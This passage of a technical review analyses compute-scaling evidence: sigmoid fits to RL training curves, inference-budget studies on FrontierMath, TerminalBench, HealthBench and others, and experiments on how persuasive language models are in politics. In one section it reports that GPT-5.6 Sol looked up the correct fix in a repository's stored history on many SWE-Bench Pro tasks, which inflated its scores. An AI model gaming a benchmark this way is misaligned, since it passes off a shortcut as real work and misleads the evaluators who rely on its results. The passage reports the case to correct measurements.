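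For the longest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. The published table of fitted values omits R₀. If R₀ was 0.25, the slope at the midpoint is 0.395 × 1.70 × 2.303/4 = 0.387, or 38.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

| GPU-hours so far | Pass rate | Local slope per tenfold | Gain from actually using ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 29.0% | 13.9 points | 29.5 points |
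| 10,909 (midpoint) | 44.8% | 38.7 points | 19.0 points |
| 25,000 | 56.7% | 24.4 points | 7.6 points |
| 50,000 | 61.7% | 10.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 100,000 | 63.6% | 3.4 points | 0.9 points |

Even for one recipe, the effect of added compute therefore depends on how much has already been used. A team that measured the slope near 11,000 GPU-hours would report a figure eleven times as large as a team that measured it at 100,000, and both would be right. The last two columns also differ, because a local slope holds only over a small range of compute. At the midpoint the model is less than 20 points below its ceiling, so no amount of compute could add the 38.7 points that the local slope implies.

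The assumed R₀ affects these numbers. Raising it by 5 points would lower the midpoint slope by 4.9 points. But q does not depend on R₀, so it is useful for judging the study's forecasts.

### Forecasting the second half of a run

In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run and extended the curve to 100,000. When they continued training, the pass rates stayed close to the curve.

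This test left only a narrow margin for telling a curve that levels off from a straight line. By the published parameters, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. With R₀ at 0.25, the curve predicted a gain of 1.9 points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. A straight line that continued the slope at 50,000 would have predicted 3.0 points, so even a forecaster who expected no levelling off would have been wrong by only about one point. The team could probably have detected a difference of that size, since 16 attempts at the same 1,000 problems leave a sampling error of at most 0.4 points.

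The other tests were similar. The team fitted smaller ScaleRL runs up to 8,000 GPU-hours and checked them at 16,000. Between those points, the standard recipe's curve rose from 90% to 97% of its total gain. For a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it at 45,000, over which it rose from 90% to 98%. These results are good evidence that a stable run levels off where the fitted curve predicts, but weaker evidence for forecasts made while the model is still on the steep part of the curve.

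The held-back test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on outside benchmarks usually moved in the same direction as the pass rate on these problems, but in runs that used less data for each update, the benchmark scores stopped rising early while the pass rate was still going up.

### Early training and the error margin

The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so the curve is unsuitable for estimating what that early compute achieves. During this period, which is about one pass through the training problems, the pass rate rises fast and almost in a straight line before it follows the sigmoid. Less stable recipes can also stall or behave oddly at this stage.

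For the longest run, fits to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 with or without the early data. A fit to all 100,000 gave 0.655, one point higher. That difference matters because the lower ceiling was only 2.8 points above the curve at 50,000 GPU-hours. Raising the ceiling by one point without changing the curve's value there would make the remaining gain more than a third larger.

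In an appendix, Khatri and colleagues estimate how much the ceiling varies by chance. They trained ScaleRL three times with the same settings, found that the fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, and suggest 0.02 as a reasonable error margin. Many scaling studies report less about chance variation, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. If the three ceilings were spaced 0.015 apart, their standard deviation would be 0.015. In a t-test using that estimate, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.09, not 0.02, for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

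They found the margin of error for the steepness, B, hard to estimate because it depends on the fitted ceiling. A curve with a slightly higher ceiling and a gentler rise can fit the same data, much as a higher floor in the Chinchilla formula can be offset by a steeper exponent. They therefore compare steepness only between recipes whose ceilings are within 0.02 of each other, and they first refit both curves using the average of the two ceilings.

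### Recipes that lead early and lose later

A recipe with a low C_mid climbs quickly, but its ceiling may be low too. Khatri and colleagues found several cases where the recipe that looked better at a small budget fell behind at a large one. The clearest involves batch size, the amount of data behind each update:

| Batch size | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint C_mid | Pass rate at 16,000 GPU-hours, if R₀ = 0.25 |
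|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 60% |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 51% |

At 16,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch is 9 points ahead. The curves cross at about 42,000, after which the larger batch leads. Letting the model write longer answers during training had a similar effect. It moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours and raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. A developer who picked recipes by their scores in short runs would have rejected both changes.

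Among the small technical changes, increasing numerical precision produced the largest improvement. In this kind of training, one group of chips generates the attempts and another updates the model. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule depends on the ratio of those probabilities, which makes it sensitive to small errors. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers on both groups of chips raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

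This gain is less certain than the error margin of 0.02 suggests, because that margin came from much longer and more stable runs. The recipe without the fix became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Leaving out the first 1,500 leaves about 2,000 GPU-hours of training, or roughly 13 evaluations, from which to estimate three parameters. The gain also depends on the rest of the recipe. When the team removed the fix from the full ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but Scout did worse.

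Likewise, removing most of the other choices in the full recipe, one at a time, changed the ceiling by no more than 0.02 and mainly affected how fast the model approached it. Some of the difference in speed was unrelated to learning. One scheduling method reached its ceiling sooner partly because it left fewer chips idle, which reduces GPU-hours but not FLOP.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses the ScaleRL equation as a way to interpret results, not as a universal law. It notes that a higher benchmark score can come from a higher ceiling, a faster approach to that ceiling, or a change in how performance is measured. Published ceilings can also mean different things. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted sigmoids to most of its runs, but when a run was too unstable to fit, it recorded the best score observed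 as the ceiling.

### A straight line that fits equally well

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line in log compute. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on 48,000 maths problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding tasks. They fitted both curves to scores on five benchmarks from the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

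Within the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues report that, on average, both accounted for more than 99% of the variation in scores (R² above 0.99). For individual benchmarks, R² ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99, so the figure above 0.99 apparently describes the average score across benchmarks, which is smoother.

The fitted lines for the maths-only model rise by 3 points per tenfold on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 13 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On AIME 2024, R² was 0.981 for the sigmoid and 0.982 for the line. Their published parameters give these scores:

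| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.6% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 30.7% | 30.2% |
| 4,000 (near the end of the fit) | 33.4% | 34.1% |
| 8,000 | 34.9% | 38.1% |
| 40,000 | 35.9% | 47.2% |
| 400,000 | 36.1% | 60.2% |

The curves stay within a point of each other over the fitted range. At ten times that compute they are 11 points apart, and at a hundred times, 24. As with the benchmark curves discussed earlier, telling them apart would require data from outside the fitted range.

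The line and the sigmoid match closely because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and the line extends the sigmoid's local slope in both directions. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model of reinforcement learning, both curves approximate the true scores over a limited range, with an error that shrinks with the square of the range's width. R² measures only the gaps between a curve and the scores already observed, so it can't show which curve bends correctly later on. It is also high for almost any rising curve when scores have climbed a long way relative to their scatter.

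With extra training, the maths-only model followed the straight line more closely than the sigmoid. The model that also practised coding levelled off. The sigmoid predicted its later scores better on the maths benchmarks, on the planning test ACPBench and on average, while the line overshot by a growing amount. On ACPBench, the line had fitted the first 200 steps slightly better, with an R² of 0.934 against 0.926, so choosing the curve with the higher R² would have given the worse forecast.

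Forecasts of performance at about twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their forecasts only on problems like those in training, so the success of those forecasts may not carry over to other subjects.

The fitted ceilings were even less dependable than the forecasts. For the maths-only model, the LiveCodeBench ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. For the other model, the ceiling on the same test was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. That model had already scored 36.7% at step 200, so switching from GPU-hours to steps cut its estimated remaining gain from about 12 points to about 1.

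Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose the straight line because they could not determine the ceilings. They trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length. Only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, came close enough to levelling off for a sigmoid fit. These models' ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and tended to be higher when pretraining loss was lower. Finding the larger models' ceilings would have taken about ten times more reinforcement learning compute per run. They warn that their straight lines are local approximations and are not evidence that the gains continue without limit.

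They also found that the slope depends on pretraining. On the harder puzzles, ten times more pretraining data raised the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute by about 1.7 points. An experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A slope measured on one pretrained model may therefore be too low for a successor with more pretraining, even if the reinforcement learning recipe stays the same.

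## Inference budgets and gains that differ by benchmark

The previous sections covered training compute, where each point on a curve is a different model or a different stage of training. Inference compute is easier to study because an evaluator can give one finished model a larger budget and keep the tasks and instructions the same. Any change in score then comes from the budget or from chance. This avoids the main problem with the capability index, where newer models had both more compute and better methods.

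Comparing different models by the tokens they use mixes the effect of extra reasoning with other differences between the models. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers in an organisation, Astra 6.2 at low effort averaged 6 reasoning tokens per run and passed 55.1% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort averaged 41,299 and passed 55.3%. Someone comparing only these two results would conclude that nearly 7,000 times as much reasoning adds 0.2 percentage points. But raising the effort setting from low to highest within the same model added 13.5 percentage points for Astra 6.2 and 26.3 for Claude Opus 5.5.

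A higher effort setting can add very little compute. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found that high effort changed GPT-5.6 Terra's average score by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to +0.7) while using only 12% more tokens, or 0.05 tenfolds on a log scale. Scaled to a tenfold increase in tokens, the interval runs from about −61 to +14 points, so the result excludes hardly any plausible effect of compute.

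Scores can also vary widely by chance. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tests agents on particle-physics analyses, and three identical sessions of Opus 5.5 at its default effort scored between 8% and 89% of an expert's result. With that much variation, the difference between two three-session averages has a standard error of about 37 points, so the benchmark could not distinguish between medium, high and maximum effort.

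### The cumulative success curve

In June 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a larger study, which set budgets in tokens. It covered up to 12 leading models and seven benchmarks, including earlier results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic took each of the other five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems
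- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions
- TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software
- HealthBench, a set of medical questions marked against doctors' criteria

Each model made five attempts at every task in each of two conditions. In one, the agent learned after each answer whether it was right (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other, it received the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer. In both conditions, the agent could keep answering until it kept repeating itself or ran out of tokens. With feedback, the attempt also ended if the agent succeeded. The limit per attempt ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on a simulated attack on a company network. AISI had results for the cybersecurity tasks under only one feedback condition.

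AISI did not rerun the models at every budget. It noted how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score, and built a cumulative success curve from those numbers:

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all attempts with κᵢ ≤ t

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score of attempt i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. Suppose three of five attempts succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens. The curve is then at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million.

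The rise between two budgets is therefore the share of attempts that first succeeded between them, so the slope depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks as well as on the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that in software and cybersecurity an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. Scores on a benchmark of short tasks will level off early, even if the model could use far more tokens on longer ones.

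A cumulative curve also can't fall, because it still counts a correct answer that the agent later replaced. When AISI counted only the first or last answer, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Separate runs at each budget can show losses. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 TerminalBench tasks at several effort levels. At extra-high effort, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Chance could easily explain the net loss of three (p = 0.58), but a cumulative curve would not have shown the eight failures.

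Cutting a long run short also differs from planning a short one. METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI agents, points out that someone with a day to work will choose a different strategy from someone with a week, and recommends telling agents their budget. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, raises the same objection to METR's own curves, which come from cutting agents off early. An agent that expected to stop after 1 million tokens might have hurried and scored higher at that budget. If so, the curve is too low at small budgets and exaggerates what a larger budget adds. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

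### The slope at the budget limit

To see whether a curve was still rising when the tokens ran out, AISI took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a slope per tenfold:

slope at the limit = (S(limit) − S(limit/2)) / log₁₀2

If success rises from 62% at 5 million tokens to 64% at 10 million, the slope is 2/0.301, or about 6.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a local slope, like those on the reinforcement learning curve.

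AISI described growth as weak if a model's score rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in inference budget, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. This cutoff is a convention, not a significance test. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success during the last doubling adds 0.2 points, so two are enough to pass the cutoff. On FrontierMath, AISI used only 12 problems, so one such success in 60 attempts adds 1.7 points, a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase.

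By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Results on the other main benchmarks were mixed. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the cutoff only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with feedback, a pattern that one or two late successes could produce.

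An earlier report, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that the success rate on cybersecurity tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of tokens. This is the straight-line relationship with log compute described in the first section. AISI cautioned that its samples were large enough to detect the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

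### Gains beyond the usual budgets

AISI also compared each score at the full budget with the score at a budget typical of published evaluations. The last column below shows the average gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Multiple | Average gain, in points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
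| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The conversion changes the ranking of the benchmarks. TerminalBench's gain is about a ninth of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, but its slope is steeper because its budget grew by only 37%. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly the same, but the budget increase for Humanity's Last Exam was almost eight times as large.

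Some of these slopes are more reliable than others. FrontierMath's needs no conversion because its budget rose exactly tenfold. The slope for Humanity's Last Exam is an average over nearly two tenfold increases, so it could hide a change in slope along the way. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the observed budgets rose only about 1.4 and 1.9 times, so their slopes describe the end of the curve and are poor guides to the gain from a full tenfold increase. HealthBench's gain is measured in points on its own marking scale, not in tasks solved.

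The usual budgets are also rough. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, so AISI got its figure of 7.3 million from the number of tokens its own runs had used after 3.3 hours, the longest limit for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes. When AISI measured from 1 million tokens instead, scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% by 10 million. If that is a relative increase, it is roughly 13 points, slightly more than FrontierMath's gain. How much TerminalBench appears to gain from a larger budget therefore depends heavily on the starting budget.

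### What the ± measures

The ± in the table is the standard deviation of the gains across models, so it describes how much models differ, not how precisely the study measured their average. The published figures for Humanity's Last Exam confirm this. The six models' gains have a ± of 12.3 with feedback and 7.5 without. If these are standard deviations, merging the twelve results gives 10.4, which matches the published value for the combined data. A standard error would have shrunk when the number of results doubled.

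The "± 11.0" in the FrontierMath result of "11.7 ± 11.0" reflects differences between models, with some gaining far more than 11.7 points and others far less. It doesn't show that the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Part of the spread is related to the models' age. The two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The average slope is therefore likely to be a poor guide for a buyer choosing a budget for a new model.

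The average gains are uncertain partly because so few models were tested. Without feedback, the average gain on FrontierMath is 11.4 points with a standard deviation of 12.8, so the standard error over six models is 12.8/√6, or 5.2. With the t distribution, the 95% interval is −2 to 25 points. A cumulative gain can't be negative, so the lower limit mainly shows how crude the method is with six models. For Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain is 8.3 points, and the same method gives an interval of 0.4 to 16. Both intervals treat the models as a random sample, although AISI chose successive generations from two companies.

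The other source of error is the choice of tasks. Each FrontierMath problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 amounts to 1.4 problems. All six models were tested on the same 12 problems, so testing more models would not correct for an unrepresentative selection. Since the gain on any one problem lies between 0 and 100 points, the standard error from this source is at most √(0.117 × 0.883/12), or 9.3 points. For the 100 questions that AISI used from Humanity's Last Exam, it is at most 3.2 points. The two benchmarks have almost the same average gain and the same kind of ±, but the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much better supported.

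### Feedback, further answers and parallel attempts

On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback nearly doubled the gain from raising the inference budget beyond its usual level, from 8.3 points to 15.5 (or from 4.4 to 8.2 points per tenfold increase in the budget). On FrontierMath, feedback made little difference (11.9 points with it and 11.4 without). The figure with feedback is realistic for work that can be checked automatically, such as code with tests, but it overstates what a user would get on an open question with no such check.

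AISI also measured the effects of letting a model answer again and of dividing the same total tokens among ten separate attempts. The last two columns give the share of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Gain from further answers, no feedback | Gain from further answers, with feedback | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
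| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Using 625 times the usual token budget raised the success rate on HealthBench by only 0.3 points in one long attempt, but by 28 points when the same number of tokens was split across ten short attempts. (The table counts an answer as a success if it scores above 0.38, the median.) A single number for the effect of inference compute on HealthBench would leave out the most important factor, which is how the tokens are divided among attempts.

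Short attempts help only if each has enough tokens to make progress. Ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, this happened only near the token limit. Parallel attempts also tended to help newer models less, with Theil–Sen trend lines sloping downwards on all five benchmarks.

The score for ten attempts counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a user needs a way to recognise the right answer, which can be hard. When *InfoOrgBench* combined three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, consensus lowered the average score by 0.2 points and majority vote raised it by 0.5. Using the answer key to choose the best run raised it by 4.5 points.

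Another experiment had similar results but weaker controls. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), agents built simple baseline models for nine tasks. Raising the time limit of one attempt from 30 to 150 minutes left the average score at 0.88. Picking the best of five attempts by their validation scores raised it to 0.90, and repeated rounds of improvement within five hours raised it to 0.96. But all but the 30-minute runs had access to documentation that often stated the published score, so extra compute may not explain the whole gain.

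### When the protocol makes a curve flat

An agent may stop long before it reaches its token budget. In AISI's study, software ended an attempt when the agent kept submitting answers with the same meaning. Without feedback, this ended every HealthBench attempt and, among unsolved attempts, 94% on FrontierMath, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of those agents never used the full budget. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows that agents in this set-up stopped finding better answers, but it is weak evidence of what they could have done with 10 million tokens. AISI leaves open whether the cause was missing medical knowledge, the grading or a poor match between the benchmark and the agent software. On TerminalBench, where the curves kept rising, 34% of the unsolved attempts ran out of tokens.

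Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, measured the gap between allowed and actual use. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a limit on how often it could use each of its web tools to answer hard research questions:

| Limit per tool | Searches actually made | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |

Accuracy rises by 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in the limit. But the agent's total cost per question rose only from 5.2 to 9.9 cents, so accuracy rises by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in cost. Both figures are rough because accuracy at the highest limit varied by about 1.2 points between runs. When Liu and colleagues added a running display of the remaining budget, accuracy rose to 12.8% at a limit of 10 and 14.6% at a limit of 100. Without the display, the agent had often stopped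 early because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

A model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can also limit the gains from added compute. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high effort. Qwen has a shorter context window than the other models tested, and all 65 runs that filled the window were Qwen's. This may explain the drop, but the drop is also within the margin of error.

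A protocol can also make a curve too steep. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a project's stored history can contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix there on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its solve rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%, so some of the apparent return to compute had come from the model looking up the fix more often.

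### A second test with budgets in dollars

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested security agents on 39 offensive challenges from Cybench and 31 questions about past incidents from BOTS v1. Most runs had a spending cap of $2.10 per task. Afterwards the team went back over each completed run and counted only the successes that had cost no more than $0.80. The gains from the spending above that level, with 95% intervals, were:

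| Model | Cybench | BOTS v1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

These intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples tasks, so unlike AISI's ± they measure sampling error for one model at a time. They show that the gains differ by benchmark, because Opus 4.8 gained much more than GPT-5.5 on Cybench, where the intervals don't overlap, but no more than GPT-5.5 on BOTS v1. Going from $0.80 to $2.10 is 0.42 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the Cybench gain for Opus 4.8 equals 45 points per tenfold increase. That slope can't last, because the model had already reached 74% and another 45 points would take it past 100%.

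The zero-width intervals do not show that the estimates are precise. DeepSeek v4 Pro had a $0.75 cap on Cybench, so there was no spending above $0.80 to assess. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained nothing from spending above $0.80 on BOTS v1, so every bootstrap resample also showed zero gain. When none of 31 questions shows a gain, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the rate of gains at about 3/31, so extra spending might still help on up to a tenth of similar questions.

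Kassianik and colleagues also reran DeepSeek v4 Flash on BOTS v1 with the cap doubled to $4.20. The score rose by 0.9 points, with an interval of −4.9 to +6.9. Scaled to a tenfold increase in the cap, that is 3 points with an interval of −16 to +23, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or none. The agent didn't know its budget, and its total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29. A separate 250-message limit cut off 14 of its 93 attempts under the higher cap, compared with 8 under the lower one. Since the agent didn't use twice the compute, even a precise estimate from these runs would not have measured the effect of doubling it.

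## Political persuasion and a small but precise compute effect

Several of the inference estimates in the last section had intervals tens of points wide. Research on political persuasion has produced a much more precise estimate. It suggests that ten times more training compute makes a language model about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive in conversation, give or take half a point. Whether that is a large effect depends on how much other factors change a model's persuasiveness.

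### How the experiments measure persuasion

Persuasion is a change in people's opinions, so a fixed answer key can't measure it. For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) recruited 25,982 US adults and randomly assigned each person one of ten policy issues, such as border restrictions or foreign aid. A random 75% read a message of about 200 words written by one of 24 language models, 5% read a message written by a human, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A model's persuasive effect is the average rating among people who read its messages minus the average among those who read nothing.

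An effect of 5 points is an average, so everyone might have moved 5 points, or a tenth of people might have moved 50 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that 5% of people changed sides.

Participants were randomly assigned to models' messages or a control group, so the difference from the control group is a sound causal estimate of each model's persuasive effect. The slope across models is weaker evidence of the effect of model size. Size was not randomly assigned, so larger models may differ from smaller ones in other ways, and the slope is estimated from 24 models no matter how many people take part.

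### From parameters to compute

A model of average size in the sample (37.9 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.77 points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count was associated with another 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87).

The logarithm is natural, so one unit is a 2.72-fold increase in parameters. Multiplying the slope by ln 10 gives 2.9 points for a tenfold increase, with an interval of 1.5 to 4.3. A reader who assumed base 10 would understate the effect of a tenfold increase by more than half.

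That is still a slope for parameters, and training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. If developers increase tokens in proportion to N^k, where N is the number of parameters, then ten times the parameters takes 10^(1+k) times the compute, and

slope per tenfold of compute = slope per tenfold of parameters / (1 + k).

If every model trains on the same amount of text, k is 0 and the slope stays at 2.9. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, k is 1 and the slope halves to 1.45.

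Most model families in the experiment were close to the first case. In the Qwen1.5 family, for example, the 72-billion-parameter model has 144 times as many parameters as the 0.5-billion-parameter model and took 180 times as much compute, which gives about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. The conversion doesn't hold between families. Llama 3 8B took nearly as much compute as Qwen1.5-32B, with a quarter of the parameters. The sizes of the two largest models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are secret. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each and got similar results when they assumed a trillion or more.

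The interval of 1.5 to 4.3 is also for the average slope across issues. The slope varied between issues with a standard deviation of about 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters, so on a new issue it could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 7.

### Diminishing returns and the argument for a ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues describe their result as "sharply diminishing returns". The returns diminish partly because the fit uses a logarithmic scale. On their fitted line, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and the next 2.9 points take another 630 billion parameters. Any straight line in log compute has diminishing returns in this sense, but it keeps rising without limit.

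The researchers base their case for a ceiling on a separate analysis. They scored each message from 0 to 3 on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, while persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size was no longer a significant predictor of persuasion. The largest models already scored 3, so a bigger model could not become more persuasive by improving on these basics.

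The 2024 preprint concluded that a ceiling was imminent. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), is more cautious, because the score might only be correlated with some other advantage of large models that the team did not measure. The score also reaches its maximum once a message is coherent and on topic, so it cannot reflect any further improvement in the argument.

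### Conversations with 17 models

The next study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), replaced the single message with a conversation. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a model for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The team randomised the model, the persuasion strategy in its prompt and whether the model received information about the person.

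The researchers estimated each model's effect relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They then fitted a line relating those effects to log₁₀ of training compute, with a separate baseline for each experiment. The 17 base models were trained with between 7.2 × 10²¹ and an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper calls this measure "effective compute", but for the open models it is 6 × parameters × tokens, which doesn't account for better algorithms.

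| Models | Points per tenfold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with the same chat tuning | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

If the errors are roughly normal, the first interval corresponds to a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the effect is clearly different from zero. The whole interval lies between 1 and 3 points. Ten times the compute is therefore worth buying for a campaign that would pay for it to gain at least 1 point, but not for one that needs at least 3.

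The second row is easier to interpret because the team trained all of those models for conversation on the same 100,000 examples, so differences in post-training can't explain why the larger ones persuade better. The third row lacks this control. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, while Grok-3, with an estimated 12 times the compute, moved it by 9.05. A line through those two models would fall by 2.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the two companies used different and undisclosed post-training, so the slope doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The compute figures are also guesses. The one for GPT-4.5 relies on industry insiders who estimated that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

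The uniformly chat-tuned models still differ in other ways. All those below 7 × 10²³ FLOP are Qwen1.5 models, and all those above 1.3 × 10²⁴ are Meta's Llama models. If Meta's pretraining data was better suited to persuasion, part of the slope of 1.83 would reflect that data rather than compute.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation may bring greater returns to scale than single messages. The slopes are not enough to confirm or rule this out, because the message slope ranges from 1.45 to 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, depending on the conversion, and the two studies used different countries and issues.

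### Compute against post-training and prompting

The same experiments measured other influences on the same scale. The compute slope turns each of them into a compute-equivalent gain, the measure used earlier for better algorithms:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(gain in points / slope)

The last column below uses the two ends of the slope's interval. It leaves out the uncertainty in the gains themselves.

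| Change | Gain in points | Compute-equivalent gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 160× | 44× to 1,900× |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 29× | 12× to 150× |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28× | 12× to 140× |
| Reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | 2.5× | 2× to 4× |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.9× | 1.6× to 2.5× |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to have the same pretraining compute, so the researchers attribute the gap to post-training. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the study, reports that the gap exceeds the predicted gain from even 100 times the compute. That is true of the central estimates (3.50 against 3.19), but the interval for the predicted gain, 2.1 to 4.3, includes 3.50. Subtracting the two versions' effects relative to the control group (11.76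 and 8.62) gives a gap of only 3.14. It is safer to conclude that seven months of post-training did about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to.

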